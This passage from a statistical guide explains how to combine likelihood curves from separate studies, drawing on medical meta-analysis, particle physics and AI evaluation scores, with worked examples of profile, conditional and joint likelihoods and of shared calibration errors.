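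### Sharing a curve instead of the data

Hospitals and insurers often cannot release patient records, but they can run an agreed analysis and release the resulting likelihood curve. Schuemie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network*, studied how best to do this. They used the Cox model, which estimates the hazard ratio, the rate of events on one treatment divided by the rate on the other. Event counts are often small even in very large databases. An earlier study of two epilepsy drugs searched ten databases with over 300 million patients and found 350,000 exposures to one drug or the other, but only 125 cases of the side effect being studied, and several databases had no cases.

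Schuemie and colleagues compared four ways to communicate a site's log-likelihood. With β for the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and leaving out constants, they are:

| Approximation | Log-likelihood at β | Numbers to share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −(β − μ)² / 2σ² | 2 |
| Skew-normal (standard form) | −(β − μ)² / 2σ² + ln Φ(α(β − μ)/σ) | 3 |
| Custom | −(β − μ)² / 2σ² · exp(γ(β − μ)) | 3 |
| Grid | Exact values at equally spaced points | 1,000 |

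Each site fits the constants μ, σ, α and γ to its own curve, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The skew-normal becomes normal when α = 0, and the custom function becomes normal when γ = 0. The grid covers hazard ratios from 0.1 to 10.

For the normal approximation, the site takes μ from the peak and σ from the curvature there. For the skew-normal and custom functions, it minimises the weighted squared difference between the true and approximate log-likelihoods at 100 points over the same range as the grid. Each point's weight is its likelihood, with a minimum of 0.001, so the fit is closest where the likelihood is high, but the tails still count. This works even when there is no peak within the range. In one database with no events in at least one group, the custom function's fitted peak was at a hazard ratio of 0.02, outside the range of interest, and the curve fell throughout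 the range. The fitted function should not be used beyond that range because it can turn upwards again, as it does at β = μ − 2/γ when γ is positive.

A site can check its approximation before sharing it. For a single parameter, it can plot the ratio of the approximate to the true likelihood near the peak, where a flat line means a good fit. Liu, Bhadra and Cleveland (2018) describe this plot in *Divide and Recombine for Large and Complex Data*, in which they split large datasets and multiply the likelihoods of the parts.

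Schuemie and colleagues then tested the approximations on simulated data. They created 540 scenarios in which all sites had the same true hazard ratio and 216 in which the ratio could vary between sites, and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. The scenarios differed in the hazard ratio, the number and size of the sites, the share of patients on each treatment and the number of groups with different baseline risks.

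The normal approximation became more biased, and its 95% intervals contained the true value less often, as the two treatment groups became more unequal in size. Its coverage fell further as the number of sites grew. This is expected because a bias that all sites share does not average out, while the combined interval narrows around the wrong value. The other three approximations were essentially unbiased. The grid improved little on the custom function, despite using 997 more numbers. When all sites had the same true hazard ratio, the intervals covered it 95.1% of the time with the custom function and 95.2% with the grid. The average bias in the log hazard ratio was 0.013 for the custom function, equivalent to an error of about 1% in the hazard ratio, and 0.000 for the grid.

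Schuemie and colleagues also had direct access to four large US insurance databases, so they could compare the approximations with a single analysis of all the patient records. They chose three antidepressant comparisons with few events: amitriptyline with citalopram for acute liver injury, nortriptyline with duloxetine for the same injury, and nortriptyline with venlafaxine for decreased libido. The table shows hazard ratios and 95% intervals, assuming the hazard ratio is the same in all four databases.

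| Comparison | All patient records together | Normal | Skew-normal | Custom | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline vs citalopram | 1.59 (0.91 to 2.70) | 1.77 (1.01 to 3.11) | 1.59 (0.88 to 2.72) | 1.60 (0.90 to 2.72) | 1.59 (0.91 to 2.69) |
| Nortriptyline vs duloxetine | 0.84 (0.28 to 2.06) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.60) | 0.83 (0.28 to 2.01) | 0.83 (0.28 to 2.05) | 0.84 (0.28 to 2.05) |
| Nortriptyline vs venlafaxine | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.03) | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.03) | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.03) | 0.76 (0.56 to 1.02) |

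In the first comparison, the normal approximation gives an interval that excludes 1, which most readers would take as statistically significant evidence that amitriptyline is riskier. The interval from the analysis of all the records includes 1, so the significance comes from the approximation alone. The estimate shifts only modestly, from 1.59 to 1.77, but that was enough to change the conventional conclusion about the drug's safety. In the other two comparisons, two of the four databases had zero counts that left the normal approximation undefined, and dropping those databases discarded evidence.

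These results support the non-normal curves for one parameter in a Cox model. Schuemie and colleagues expect the method to be useful for logistic and Poisson regression too, but they did not test it on either. They also warn that approximating several parameters at once may be intractable.

Later software uses a much smaller grid. *Effect estimate synthesis using non-normal likelihood approximations*, a guide from OHDSI, the health-data network behind this work, describes a version that records the log-likelihood and its slope at eight points and at the peak, if one exists. The software interpolates between these points, so a site needs to share only nine rows of three numbers.

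### A headline score

A score of 20% alone isn't enough to draw a likelihood curve, because it could mean 1 success in 5 or 200 in 1,000, and those counts give curves of very different widths. If we know the number of tasks and each task had one attempt, we can usually work out the number of successes from the score. With fewer than 100 tasks, even a percentage rounded to a whole number can match only one count.

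A score that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is harder to use, because converting it to a single-attempt rate depends on how the success rate varies between tasks. A single-attempt rate of 10% gives a score of 41% if every task is equally hard, but only 10% if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest.

We can still write down a likelihood for the single-attempt rate when a study reports only how many tasks a model solved at least once in several attempts. Suppose the model solved 16 of 40 tasks in five attempts each. If all tasks are equally hard, the best-fitting single-attempt rate is 9.7%. If the model solves each task either always or never, the best-fitting rate is 40%. Any rate in between fits equally well with a suitable spread of difficulty, so the profile log-likelihood is flat from 9.7% to 40%. With the usual 95% cutoff, the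 interval runs from 5.8% to 55.5%. A combined analysis can use the whole curve, whereas converting the result to a single rate would hide this uncertainty.

When a study releases all its attempts, conversion in the other direction is straightforward. Suppose the model succeeded in y of m attempts at a task. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the standard unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k no larger than m:

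1 − C(m − y, k) / C(m, k)

For 2 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, this is 78%. The shortcut of plugging the observed rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 67% and is too low on average. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent.

If k exceeds the number of attempts, one has to extrapolate. Tironi and colleagues fit a beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the spread of success probabilities across tasks. They used five attempts per task to predict results for sixty. They averaged the errors for two measures, the chance that all the attempts succeed and the any-success rate averaged over one to sixty attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the mean error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the shortcut. On two collections of mathematics competitions, with 30 to 53 problems each competition, it was 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and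 14.8. The fitted model is clearly more accurate than the shortcut, but its predictions for many attempts depend on how many tasks have success probabilities just above zero. Five failures in a row barely help distinguish a task with a 1% chance of success from an impossible one, so these predictions rely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

### What to publish

Particle physicists agreed at a workshop in 2000 that experiments should publish likelihood functions with their measurements. According to *HS3* (2026), a proposal for a common file format, experiments now do so routinely but still lack a consistent format that different software can read. Some experiments could instead publish a machine-learning model trained to imitate the likelihood. *Reinterpretation of LHC Results for New Physics* (2020) cautions that such a model has to be accurate across the entire range of parameters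 that later users might need. The same caution applies to a fitted skew-normal or custom curve.

For AI evaluations, the most useful release is a table with one row per run, listing the task, the attempt number, the outcome, the tokens used and whether the run reached its budget. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a format for much of this, with one record for the whole evaluation and a linked record for each sample's outcome. An evaluator who cannot publish dangerous tasks can replace the task names with codes. If evaluators who use the same tasks also use the same codes, analysts can find the overlap without seeing the tasks. The protocol should accompany the table, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes entries for changes made during the evaluation, differences between runs and ways to obtain the outputs.

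If run-level data must stay private, the evaluator can publish, for each task category, how many tasks the model solved zero times, once, twice and so on. Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance between problems, the variance between runs of the same problem and the correlation ρ, all of which require at least two runs per problem. If the result comes from a more complex statistical model, the evaluator should publish the log-likelihood on a grid, along with the grid's range, the nuisance parameters profiled out and any prior used. At minimum, the evaluator should publish an estimate with intervals at several confidence levels and the method used to calculate them.

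When studies share a nuisance parameter, such as the effect of a larger budget, each should publish its log-likelihood over both that parameter and the parameter of interest, instead of a one-dimensional curve. A grid with 50 values of each has only 2,500 entries, and it lets the analyst add the studies' log-likelihoods before profiling out the shared parameter.

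## Multiplying profile likelihoods: when it is exact and when it fails

Once every study has supplied a profile log-likelihood for the target quantity, an analyst can simply add the curves. Under three conditions, the sum is exactly the profile log-likelihood that a joint model of all the raw data would give, so the analyst doesn't need the raw data to obtain it.

### Why the maximum splits

Suppose there are K studies. Study j has the log-likelihood ℓⱼ(θ, νⱼ), where θ is the target quantity and νⱼ stands for the nuisance parameters of that study. The conditions are:

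- The studies are independent, so their log-likelihoods add.
- θ has the same value in every study.
- Each study has its own nuisance parameters, which can take any value regardless of the values in other studies.

At a given θ, the joint model's profile log-likelihood is the highest value that ℓ₁(θ, ν₁) + … + ℓ_K(θ, ν_K) can reach as all the nuisance parameters vary. The sum can't exceed the total of the separate maxima, because no term can exceed its own maximum. It does reach that total when every νⱼ takes its best-fitting value, and the last condition allows them all to do so at once. Therefore

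max over all ν of Σ ℓⱼ(θ, νⱼ) = Σ [max over νⱼ of ℓⱼ(θ, νⱼ)]

The left side is the joint model's profile likelihood, and the right side is the pooled one. The equality holds for studies of any size, without a normal approximation. If two studies had to share the same value of ν, the value that maximized one study's likelihood would usually not maximize the other's, and the left side would then be lower than the right.

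Studies that each make a comparison under their own conditions can meet all three requirements. Clinical trials with different baseline risks but the same odds ratio are the standard case. For an AI example, suppose two more invented evaluators, D and E, each test an older and a newer model. They use different tasks and harnesses, and each run is a separate task.

| Evaluator (invented) | Older model | Newer model | Odds ratio | Drop in log-likelihood from peak to odds ratio 1 |
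|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| E | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 2.33 | 1.68 |

The older model succeeded on 10% of D's tasks and 50% of E's. The analyst doesn't have to explain this gap, because each evaluator's baseline is a separate nuisance parameter. Only the odds ratio has to be the same for both. Neither evaluator's data alone can exclude an odds ratio of 1, since each log profile likelihood is less than the cutoff of 1.92 below its peak there. The sum of the two log profiles peaks at 2.55 and is 3.23 lower at 1, so the combined interval, from 1.24 to 5.44, excludes 1. A logistic regression on all 160 runs, with one odds ratio and a baseline for each evaluator, gives the same estimate and interval.

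### What the raw data would add

Many analysts have only an estimate and a standard error from each study. Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, showed that combining these summaries is asymptotically as precise as analysing the individual-level data for all commonly used parametric and semiparametric models. The result holds if the main parameter has the same value in every study, the nuisance parameters are distinct between studies, and the summaries come from maximum likelihood. "Asymptotically" here means that every study grows large while the number of studies stays fixed.

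The factorisation explains why. Near its peak, the profile log-likelihood of a large study is close to a parabola, −(θ − θ̂ⱼ)²/2sⱼ², where θ̂ⱼ is the study's estimate and sⱼ its standard error. The sum of several parabolas is another parabola. Its peak is at

θ̂ = Σ(θ̂ⱼ/sⱼ²) / Σ(1/sⱼ²)

and its standard error is 1/√Σ(1/sⱼ²). This is the ordinary weighted average of meta-analysis. Since the exact profiles add up to the joint profile, their curvatures add up to the joint curvature, and the joint model can't be more precise than the average. For D and E, the weighted average of the log odds ratios gives an odds ratio of 2.55 with an interval from 1.21 to 5.34, so forty runs per model are already enough for a good approximation.

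Slud, Vonta and Kagan (2018), in *Combining estimators of a common parameter across samples*, extend the result to other kinds of estimator and to studies that each estimate only part of a shared set of parameters. They also show that knowing each study's nuisance parameter estimates would not improve the asymptotic precision, as long as those parameters are unconnected.

Their example shows how far small studies can be from this ideal. They reanalysed a trial of two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer, with 570 patients in 18 centres or groups of centres, the smallest with 17 patients. In each, they fitted a survival model with seven coefficients, including the treatment effect. The weighted average of the treatment effects had a standard error of 0.051, compared with 0.068 from a single model for all the patients. There is no theoretical reason for separate analyses to be more precise,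 so the smaller standard error is probably misleading, at least partly because the model overfits the smallest centres.

Raw data are worth having for other purposes, such as applying the same inclusion rules to every study, checking the models, or examining whether the effect differs between kinds of patient.

### Why analyses of the same patients still disagree

In medical statistics, a *one-stage* analysis fits one model to the patient records from all the trials, and a *two-stage* analysis estimates the effect in each trial and then combines the estimates. Burke, Ensor and Riley (2016), in *Meta-analysis using individual participant data*, give ten reasons why the two can produce different results from the same records. Most concern the models' assumptions, not the number of stages. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, reach the same conclusion and add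 the vitamin D example in the table below. Brackets in the table contain 95% intervals unless they give a standard error (SE).

| Quantity | Two-stage | One-stage | Difference in assumptions | Results after matching them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for giving up smoking with nicotine gum | 1.77 (1.26 to 2.49) | 1.40 (1.02 to 1.92) | The one-stage model gave both trials the same baseline | 1.77 and 1.80 |
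| Change in the effect of blood-pressure treatment per year of age | −0.049 (−0.115 to 0.017) | −0.067 (−0.094 to −0.040) | The one-stage model mixed differences between patients with differences between trials | −0.049 and −0.050 |
| Effect of selegiline on a cognitive score at four months | 0.75 (SE 0.57) | 0.34 (SE 0.48) | The two-stage analysis ignored the correlation between time points | 0.33 and 0.34 |
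| Odds ratio for respiratory infection with vitamin D | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.93) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) | The methods estimated the variation between trials differently | 0.88 and 0.88 |

Adding up counts from different studies before comparing groups is an easy mistake to make, as the nicotine gum result illustrates. If we add up the runs of D and E, the older model has 24 successes in 80 and the newer one 38 in 80, an odds ratio of 2.11. This is lower than either evaluator's own odds ratio, although each evaluator tested both models equally often. The odds ratio for a mixture of easy and hard tasks is generally closer to 1 than the odds ratio within each group. A joint model should therefore include a separate baseline for each study. Burke and colleagues report that some researchers still omit these baselines.

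In the blood-pressure example, the mixed estimate has the narrower interval and looks statistically significant. But trials with older patients may also differ in other ways that affect how well the treatment works. Comparing patients within each trial avoids this problem. A two-stage analysis does this automatically because it estimates the change with age separately in every trial. In a one-stage model, the analyst has to separate within-trial and between-trial comparisons explicitly.

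Not every selegiline trial measured the drug's effect at all six time points. The two-stage analysis initially combined the results for each time point separately, so a trial with no four-month measurement contributed nothing to the four-month estimate. Once the second stage included the correlations between time points, the trial's other measurements helped to estimate the missing one. A set of one-dimensional curves also leaves out correlations, so it has the same limitation when the target consists of several related quantities.

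Another of Burke and colleagues' examples combines three studies of whether erythema, a reddening of the skin, predicts deep vein thrombosis. Mantel–Haenszel, a common two-stage method for event counts, gives an odds ratio of 1.28 (p = 0.070). One-stage logistic regression gives 1.35 (p = 0.029), so only the one-stage result is significant at the conventional 5% level. The results differ because the methods weight the studies differently, not because one method has access to the patient records. The logistic model has one odds ratio and a separate baseline for each study, so adding the exact profile log-likelihoods would reproduce its result.

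Riley and colleagues recommend the one-stage approach when most studies have few participants or events, because the usual second stage treats each estimate as normally distributed with a known variance. Otherwise, they recommend either approach. Adding exact curves also avoids this assumption. In *Meta-analysis of Gaussian individual patient data*, Morris, Fisher and colleagues (2018) found that the two approaches are about equally precise for continuous outcomes when they make the same assumptions. They warn that software defaults often make different ones. A typical one-stage regression assumes that patients' outcomes vary equally around the fitted line in every trial, while a two-stage analysis usually estimates this variation separately for each trial.

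### Testing whether the three evaluators share one success rate

The original evaluators A, B and C did not compare two models, so they have no baselines to remove. If we assume the true rate was the same under all three protocols, pooling their curves gives an estimate of 22/120, or 18.3%.

A likelihood-ratio test checks this assumption by comparing how well one common rate and three separate rates fit the data. The table gives the log-likelihoods without the binomial constants, which cancel.

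| Evaluator | Log-likelihood at its own rate | Log-likelihood at 18.3% | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 of 40) | −7.94 | −11.09 | 3.15 |
| B (8 of 40) | −20.02 | −20.05 | 0.04 |
| C (12 of 40) | −24.43 | −26.03 | 1.59 |
| Total | −52.39 | −57.17 | 4.78 |

The test statistic is twice the total drop, about 9.6. If the rates were equal, it would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, because the larger model has three free rates and the smaller one has one. The p-value is therefore exp(−9.56/2), about 0.008. The approximation isn't perfect at these counts. Pearson's test, which compares the observed counts with those expected under a common rate, gives a statistic of 8.5 and a p-value of about 0.015. Either way, the data are hard to reconcile with a single success rate. Evaluator A accounts for two-thirds of the drop, but we can't determine from this test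 whether A's small budget is the reason.

If the three evaluators had run half as many tasks and seen the same rates, with 1, 4 and 6 successes in 20, the statistic would halve to 4.8 and the p-value would be 0.09. The usual 5% test would then not reject a common rate, even though the observed rates would still range from 5% to 30%. If these were also the true rates, a test with 20 tasks per evaluator would detect the difference only about half the time, by the standard large-sample approximation.

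A p-value above 5% can thus mean that the rates are similar or that the studies are too small to distinguish them. An interval for the difference helps to separate these cases. With 6 successes in 20 for C and 1 in 20 for A, the odds ratio is 8.1, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.9 to 75. These data are compatible with equal rates and with odds of success 75 times as high for C as for A. An analyst who pools because the test did not reject would report a narrow interval that depends on a barely tested assumption of equal rates. In very large studies, the test can reject because of differences too small to matter.

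We could avoid assuming a common rate by giving each evaluator a separate protocol effect that can take any value. This satisfies all three conditions for exact pooling. But each count provides information only about the sum of the target log-odds and the protocol effect, so each profile is flat, and their total contains no information about θ. To learn anything about the success rate with 50M tokens and harness 1, the analyst has to restrict the protocol effects, for example by assuming a curve for the effect of budget.

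### Many small studies

The factorisation is exact even when every study is tiny, but the joint profile can then be wrong. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in 1948. Each new study brings another nuisance parameter, so the errors in estimating these parameters do not average out, however many studies we add.

Matched pairs are an extreme case. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt every task once. On task i, the older model has log-odds of success αᵢ and the newer one αᵢ + β. The task's difficulty determines αᵢ, and the log odds ratio β is the same for all tasks. Each task is in effect a study with two observations and its own baseline.

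If both models succeed, the fit becomes perfect as αᵢ goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. If both fail, the same happens as αᵢ goes to minus infinity. These *concordant* pairs therefore add nothing to the profile for β. In the *discordant* pairs, exactly one model succeeds. For a given β, the best-fitting αᵢ in such a pair is −β/2, which places the two models' log-odds at equal distances on either side of zero. The newer model's fitted success probability is then

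q = exp(β/2) / (1 + exp(β/2))

and the older model's is 1 − q. The probability that only the newer model succeeds is q², and the probability that only the older one does is (1 − q)². If there are n₁ pairs of the first kind and n₀ of the second, the profile log-likelihood is

2n₁ ln q + 2n₀ ln(1 − q)

This peaks at q = n₁/(n₁ + n₀), so the estimate of β is 2 ln(n₁/n₀).

Under the true model, the outcome where only the newer model succeeds is exp(β) times as probable as the outcome where only the older one does, however difficult the task. As the number of tasks grows, n₁/n₀ therefore approaches exp(β), and the profile likelihood estimate approaches 2β, double the true log odds ratio. This squares the odds ratio, and Breslow and Day point out in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets* that a true value of 2 will tend to appear as 4. Fitting one large model with a baseline for every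 task doesn't help, because it produces the same profile likelihood.

The bias falls quickly as the studies grow. Breslow and Day calculate that with two observations in each group instead of one, a true odds ratio of 2 tends to appear as about 2.5. With ten in each group, the error is about 4% for a true odds ratio of 2 and about 15% for a true odds ratio of 10. For studies with forty runs per model, like those of D and E, the estimate of a true odds ratio of 2 should be only about 1% too high.

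### Conditional likelihood

The remedy is to use a part of the data whose probability does not depend on the baselines. If we know that exactly one model succeeded on a task, the probability that it was the newer one is

exp(β) / (1 + exp(β))

The difficulty αᵢ has cancelled. The product of these probabilities over the discordant pairs is the *conditional likelihood*. Its only unknown is β, however many tasks there are, and it peaks at β = ln(n₁/n₀), which converges to the true value.

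Breslow and Day apply this to 63 pairs from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer, each consisting of a woman with the disease and a similar woman without it. In 29 pairs only the woman with cancer had taken oestrogens, and in 3 pairs only the other woman had. The conditional estimate of the odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.7, with an approximate 95% interval of 2.9 to 31.7. The profile likelihood would also show a strong association but would exaggerate it, giving an odds ratio of 93. It would also exaggerate the evidence against an odds ratio of 1, where the log-likelihood would be 24.5 below its maximum instead of 12.2.

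The same method works for larger studies. Suppose a study has n₁ runs of the newer model, n₀ runs of the older one and t successes in total. If ψ is the odds ratio, the probability that a of the successes belong to the newer model is

P(a | t) = C(n₁, a) · C(n₀, t − a) · ψᵃ / Σᵤ C(n₁, u) · C(n₀, t − u) · ψᵘ

where u runs over every possible number of successes for the newer model. The baseline has again disappeared. Each study can publish the logarithm of this expression as a curve in ψ, and the analyst adds the curves as before. For D and E, the change lowers the combined estimate only from 2.55 to about 2.52. It would matter far more if the same 160 runs came from eighty evaluators who each ran the two models once.

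Conditional likelihood ignores the concordant pairs, which made up 31 of the 63 pairs in the cancer study. Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, propose a way to use them. One can also assume that the baselines come from a common distribution, which replaces a separate parameter for every pair with a few parameters for the distribution. In a worked example for metafor, an R package for meta-analysis, a model with normally distributed baselines gives a log odds ratio of 0.81, the same as the conditional estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but the assumed distribution could be wrong in other data.

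The cancellation also depends on using the odds ratio. With a risk ratio or an absolute difference in success rates, fixing the total number of successes does not remove the baseline. With the odds ratio, the conditional likelihood contains no baseline, so it can estimate how much better the newer model is but not how often it succeeds.

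## Fitting one model with shared parameters

Adding profile likelihoods is exact only if each study's nuisance parameters can take any value regardless of their values in the other studies. This condition fails for evaluators A and B if extra tokens help the model equally in both tests, because the two studies then have the same budget effect. A joint model can include that effect as a single shared parameter.

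### The joint likelihood

Let θ be the target quantity, λ a nuisance parameter that the studies share, and νⱼ the nuisance parameters that belong to study j alone. For K independent studies, the joint likelihood is

L(θ, λ, ν₁, …, ν_K) = L₀(λ) · L₁(θ, λ, ν₁) · … · L_K(θ, λ, ν_K)

The factor L₀ is the likelihood of any outside evidence about λ, such as an experiment that compared an AI judge with human graders. Without such evidence, we leave L₀ out.

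The investigators in each study can still profile out their own νⱼ before sharing anything, which leaves a log-likelihood ℓⱼ(θ, λ). The analyst adds these functions and only then maximises over λ. *Probability and Statistical Inference*, a text on combining physics experiments, recommends the Bayesian version of this order, in which experimenters average over the nuisance parameters specific to their own experiment and report a likelihood that still contains the common ones.

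Pooling of profiles maximises over λ within each study and adds afterwards. At any value of θ,

max over λ of Σ ℓⱼ(θ, λ) ≤ Σ [max over λⱼ of ℓⱼ(θ, λⱼ)]

On the right side, λ has a subscript because each study is maximized over its own λ. One study may reach its maximum at λ = 5 and another at λ = 3, and the pooled curve adds the two maxima even though the model has only one λ.

### What pooling loses

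We can calculate the loss exactly when each log-likelihood is quadratic, as it nearly is around the peak in a large study. Apart from a constant, study j then has

ℓⱼ(θ, λ) = −½ [aⱼ(θ − θ̂ⱼ)² + 2bⱼ(θ − θ̂ⱼ)(λ − λ̂ⱼ) + cⱼ(λ − λ̂ⱼ)²]

where θ̂ⱼ and λ̂ⱼ are the study's own estimates. The constant aⱼ is the information about θ that the study would provide if we knew λ, and cⱼ is the information about λ if we knew θ. The constant bⱼ links the two. If it is zero, changing θ does not change the best-fitting λ. Otherwise, the best-fitting λ moves by −bⱼ/cⱼ for every unit that θ moves.

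Profiling out λ leaves a parabola in θ with information aⱼ − bⱼ²/cⱼ, and the standard error is one over the square root of the information. The two methods therefore give

- pooled profiles: Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ²/cⱼ)
- joint fit: Σaⱼ − (Σbⱼ)²/Σcⱼ

With rⱼ = bⱼ/cⱼ and r̄ = Σbⱼ/Σcⱼ, the joint fit's advantage is Σcⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)². This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when rⱼ is the same in every study. In that case, a change in θ shifts every study's best-fitting λ by the same amount. Forcing the λ values to be equal then lowers the maximized log-likelihood by the same amount at every θ, so the two methods give the same estimate and standard error.

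Suppose a score rises linearly with x = log₂(budget/target budget), so x is −1 at half the target budget and 1 at double. The target quantity θ is the score at x = 0, and λ is the points gained per doubling of the budget. A low-budget study measures the score at x = −2 and −1, and a high-budget study measures it at x = 1 and 2. Each measurement has a standard error of 1, so a is the number of measurements, b is the sum of their x values, and c is the sum of the squares of those x values.

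| Analysis | a | b | c | Information about θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-budget study alone | 2 | −3 | 5 | 2 − 9/5 = 0.2 | 2.24 |
| High-budget study alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 − 9/5 = 0.2 | 2.24 |
| Pooled profiles | | | | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.58 |
| Joint fit | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 − 0/10 = 4 | 0.50 |

The joint fit yields ten times as much information as pooled profiles from the same four measurements. Pooled profiles would need ten times as many measurements at each budget to match it.

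Some invented scores show where the information comes from. The low-budget study records 32 and 37, and the high-budget study records 44 and 47. The low-budget scores rise by 5 points per doubling and extrapolate to 42 at the target budget. The high-budget scores rise by 3 points per doubling and extrapolate back to 41. Pooling the profiles gives 41.5. The joint fit gives 40.0, which is below both studies' own estimates, because it must use one slope for both studies. If the score at the target budget were 42, the low-budget data would fit best with a slope of 5 and the high-budget data with a slope of 2.4. At 40.0, the two best-fitting slopes are nearly equal.

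If both studies had used x = −2 and −1, the joint information would be 4 − 36/10 = 0.4, the same as for pooled profiles. Sharing the slope would not help, because both studies would have the same weakness.

Evaluators A and B are the opposite extreme. Each tested only one budget, so if the model allows each evaluator its own budget effect, both profiles are flat, and so is their sum. A joint model with a common slope does produce an estimate, provided that the relationship stays linear up to 50M tokens.

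### Detector tracks and particle decays

*Combining parameter values or p-values* (Lyons and Chapon, 2018) illustrates this problem with a particle that travels in a straight line through six detector planes, three close together and then, after a gap, three more. Three neighbouring planes fix the gradient poorly, which also makes the intercept uncertain. Fitting one line to all six points determines both far more precisely. When both groups of planes lie on the same side of the origin, the intercept and gradient from the combined fit can each fall outside the range of the two separate estimates.

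In that arrangement, Lyons and Chapon also add the two profile likelihoods for the intercept. The sum is only slightly narrower than the better group's curve and peaks near that curve's peak, far from the intercept of the line through all six points. The two groups have the same best-fitting gradient overall, but at any intercept other than that line's, their best-fitting gradients differ, and the profiles do not show this.

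Lyons and Chapon conclude that combining profile likelihoods is not sensible, which is right for their example but not for studies that share only the target. They also show that the raw data are unnecessary here, because combining each group's intercept, gradient and the covariance matrix of the two gives exactly the same line as fitting all six points. Cosmologists benefit in the same way when they estimate how much of the universe is dark energy. Supernovae, the cosmic microwave background and the distribution of galaxies each leave a wide range of possible values, but each relates the amount of dark energy to the amount of dark matter differently, so together they determine the amount of dark energy well.

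Ben-Haim, Brun and colleagues (2014), in *JFIT*, measured the gain from joint fitting on simulated data. They generated 100 datasets modelled on an experiment that studied how B mesons decay, and treated each of the 4,950 possible pairs as two experiments to combine. They estimated one parameter, which describes a difference between the decays of the particles and their antiparticles. The joint fit had a smaller uncertainty than a weighted average in 88% of the pairs. For one pair, which they call more extreme than average but not uncommon, they also added the two profile curves. The joint estimate was outside the range of the two separate estimates, closer to the true value, and more precise than the estimate from the summed curves.

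The gain in accuracy was less impressive. Joint estimates were closer to the truth more often, but mainly among the pairs where the two methods differed most. With the smallest differences excluded, the joint fit was closer in 918 pairs and the average in 911. With a stricter cutoff, the counts were 126 and 71. The 4,950 pairs reuse the same 100 datasets, so they are not independent tests. In another simulation, of two experiments measuring the rate at which a particle appears, the average's statistical uncertainty was only about 1% larger than the joint fit's. The gain can be this uneven because, according to the formula, it depends on how much bⱼ/cⱼ varies between the studies.

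Ben-Haim and colleagues' software is useful where organisations cannot share data. A central program sends trial values of the shared parameters to a program at each experiment, which maximises the likelihood over that experiment's own parameters and returns a single log-likelihood. The central program then adjusts the values and repeats this until it finds the maximum. Companies with confidential cyber tasks could run a joint analysis this way without revealing the tasks, although they would first have to agree on a model.

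### Counting a shared error twice

In the straight-line example, pooling makes the result too uncertain. Pooling can also make a result look far too certain if every study's curve includes the same outside evidence about a shared parameter.

Suppose two studies estimate the same score, each with a statistical standard error of 0.2. Both use the same AI judge. A calibration experiment has corrected the judge's average generosity, but the correction itself has a standard error of 0.3. Each study correctly reports a total standard error of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. An analyst who treats the two as independent divides by √2 and gets 0.25. But averaging two studies reduces only the statistical part, because any remaining error in the judge raises or lowers both scores together. The correct standard error is

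√(0.2²/2 + 0.3²) = 0.33

Adding studies makes the mistake worse. With twenty such studies, the calculation based on independence gives an error of 0.08, while the correct one gives 0.30. Only a better calibration experiment could reduce the error much below 0.30.

The calibration experiment gives a likelihood L₀(λ) for the judge's remaining error λ, a normal curve with standard deviation 0.3. Each study's published profile already includes L₀, so adding two profiles counts the calibration experiment twice. A joint model built from two likelihoods that each contain L₀ also counts it twice and again gives 0.25. Each study should therefore publish its likelihood without the calibration term, and the analyst should multiply the combined likelihood by L₀ once.

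*A method and tool for combining differential or inclusive measurements* (Kieseler, 2018) does this for studies that have already included the outside evidence. The input is each study's estimates and its matrix of second derivatives, which contains a, b and c for all the parameters, including the nuisance parameters. The method subtracts the outside evidence from each matrix, adds the studies, and puts the evidence back once. In 20,000 simulated combinations with strongly correlated errors, the combined value always differed from the full joint likelihood's value by less than 5% of its uncertainty. When Kieseler ignored the correlations between parameters within each study, as a common averaging method does, some combined values were clearly wrong, and some uncertainties were too small or much too large.

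Kieseler's software also lets the analyst vary the assumed correlation between two studies' errors, which helps when two evaluators used different versions of a judge. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two calibration errors gives a combined standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.25 if the errors are independent and 0.33 if they are fully shared.

Ignoring a shared error can also hide a disagreement between studies. Suppose the two scores differ by 0.8. If the judge's error is independent in each study, the difference has a standard error of 0.51, and the gap is unremarkable (p = 0.12). But if both studies share the error, it cancels in the difference, leaving a standard error of 0.28. The gap is then 2.8 standard errors (p = 0.005), which the shared error cannot explain.

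A shared error need not affect both studies equally. Suppose the judge decides twice as many borderline cases in one study, so its error contributes 0.6 there and 0.3 in the other. The best weights are then −0.29 for the study that depends more on the judge and 1.29 for the other. These weights put the combined value outside the range of the two inputs, which Lyons and Chapon explain can be reasonable when the errors are strongly correlated. If the study that depends more on the judge has the higher score, the judge was probably generous, so both scores are probably too high. Combining the studies lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.36 for the better study alone to 0.34, and this gain depends on knowing that the judge's influence is twice as large in one study. Without good evidence for that ratio, it would be safer to use the better study alone.

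### The cost of sharing a parameter wrongly

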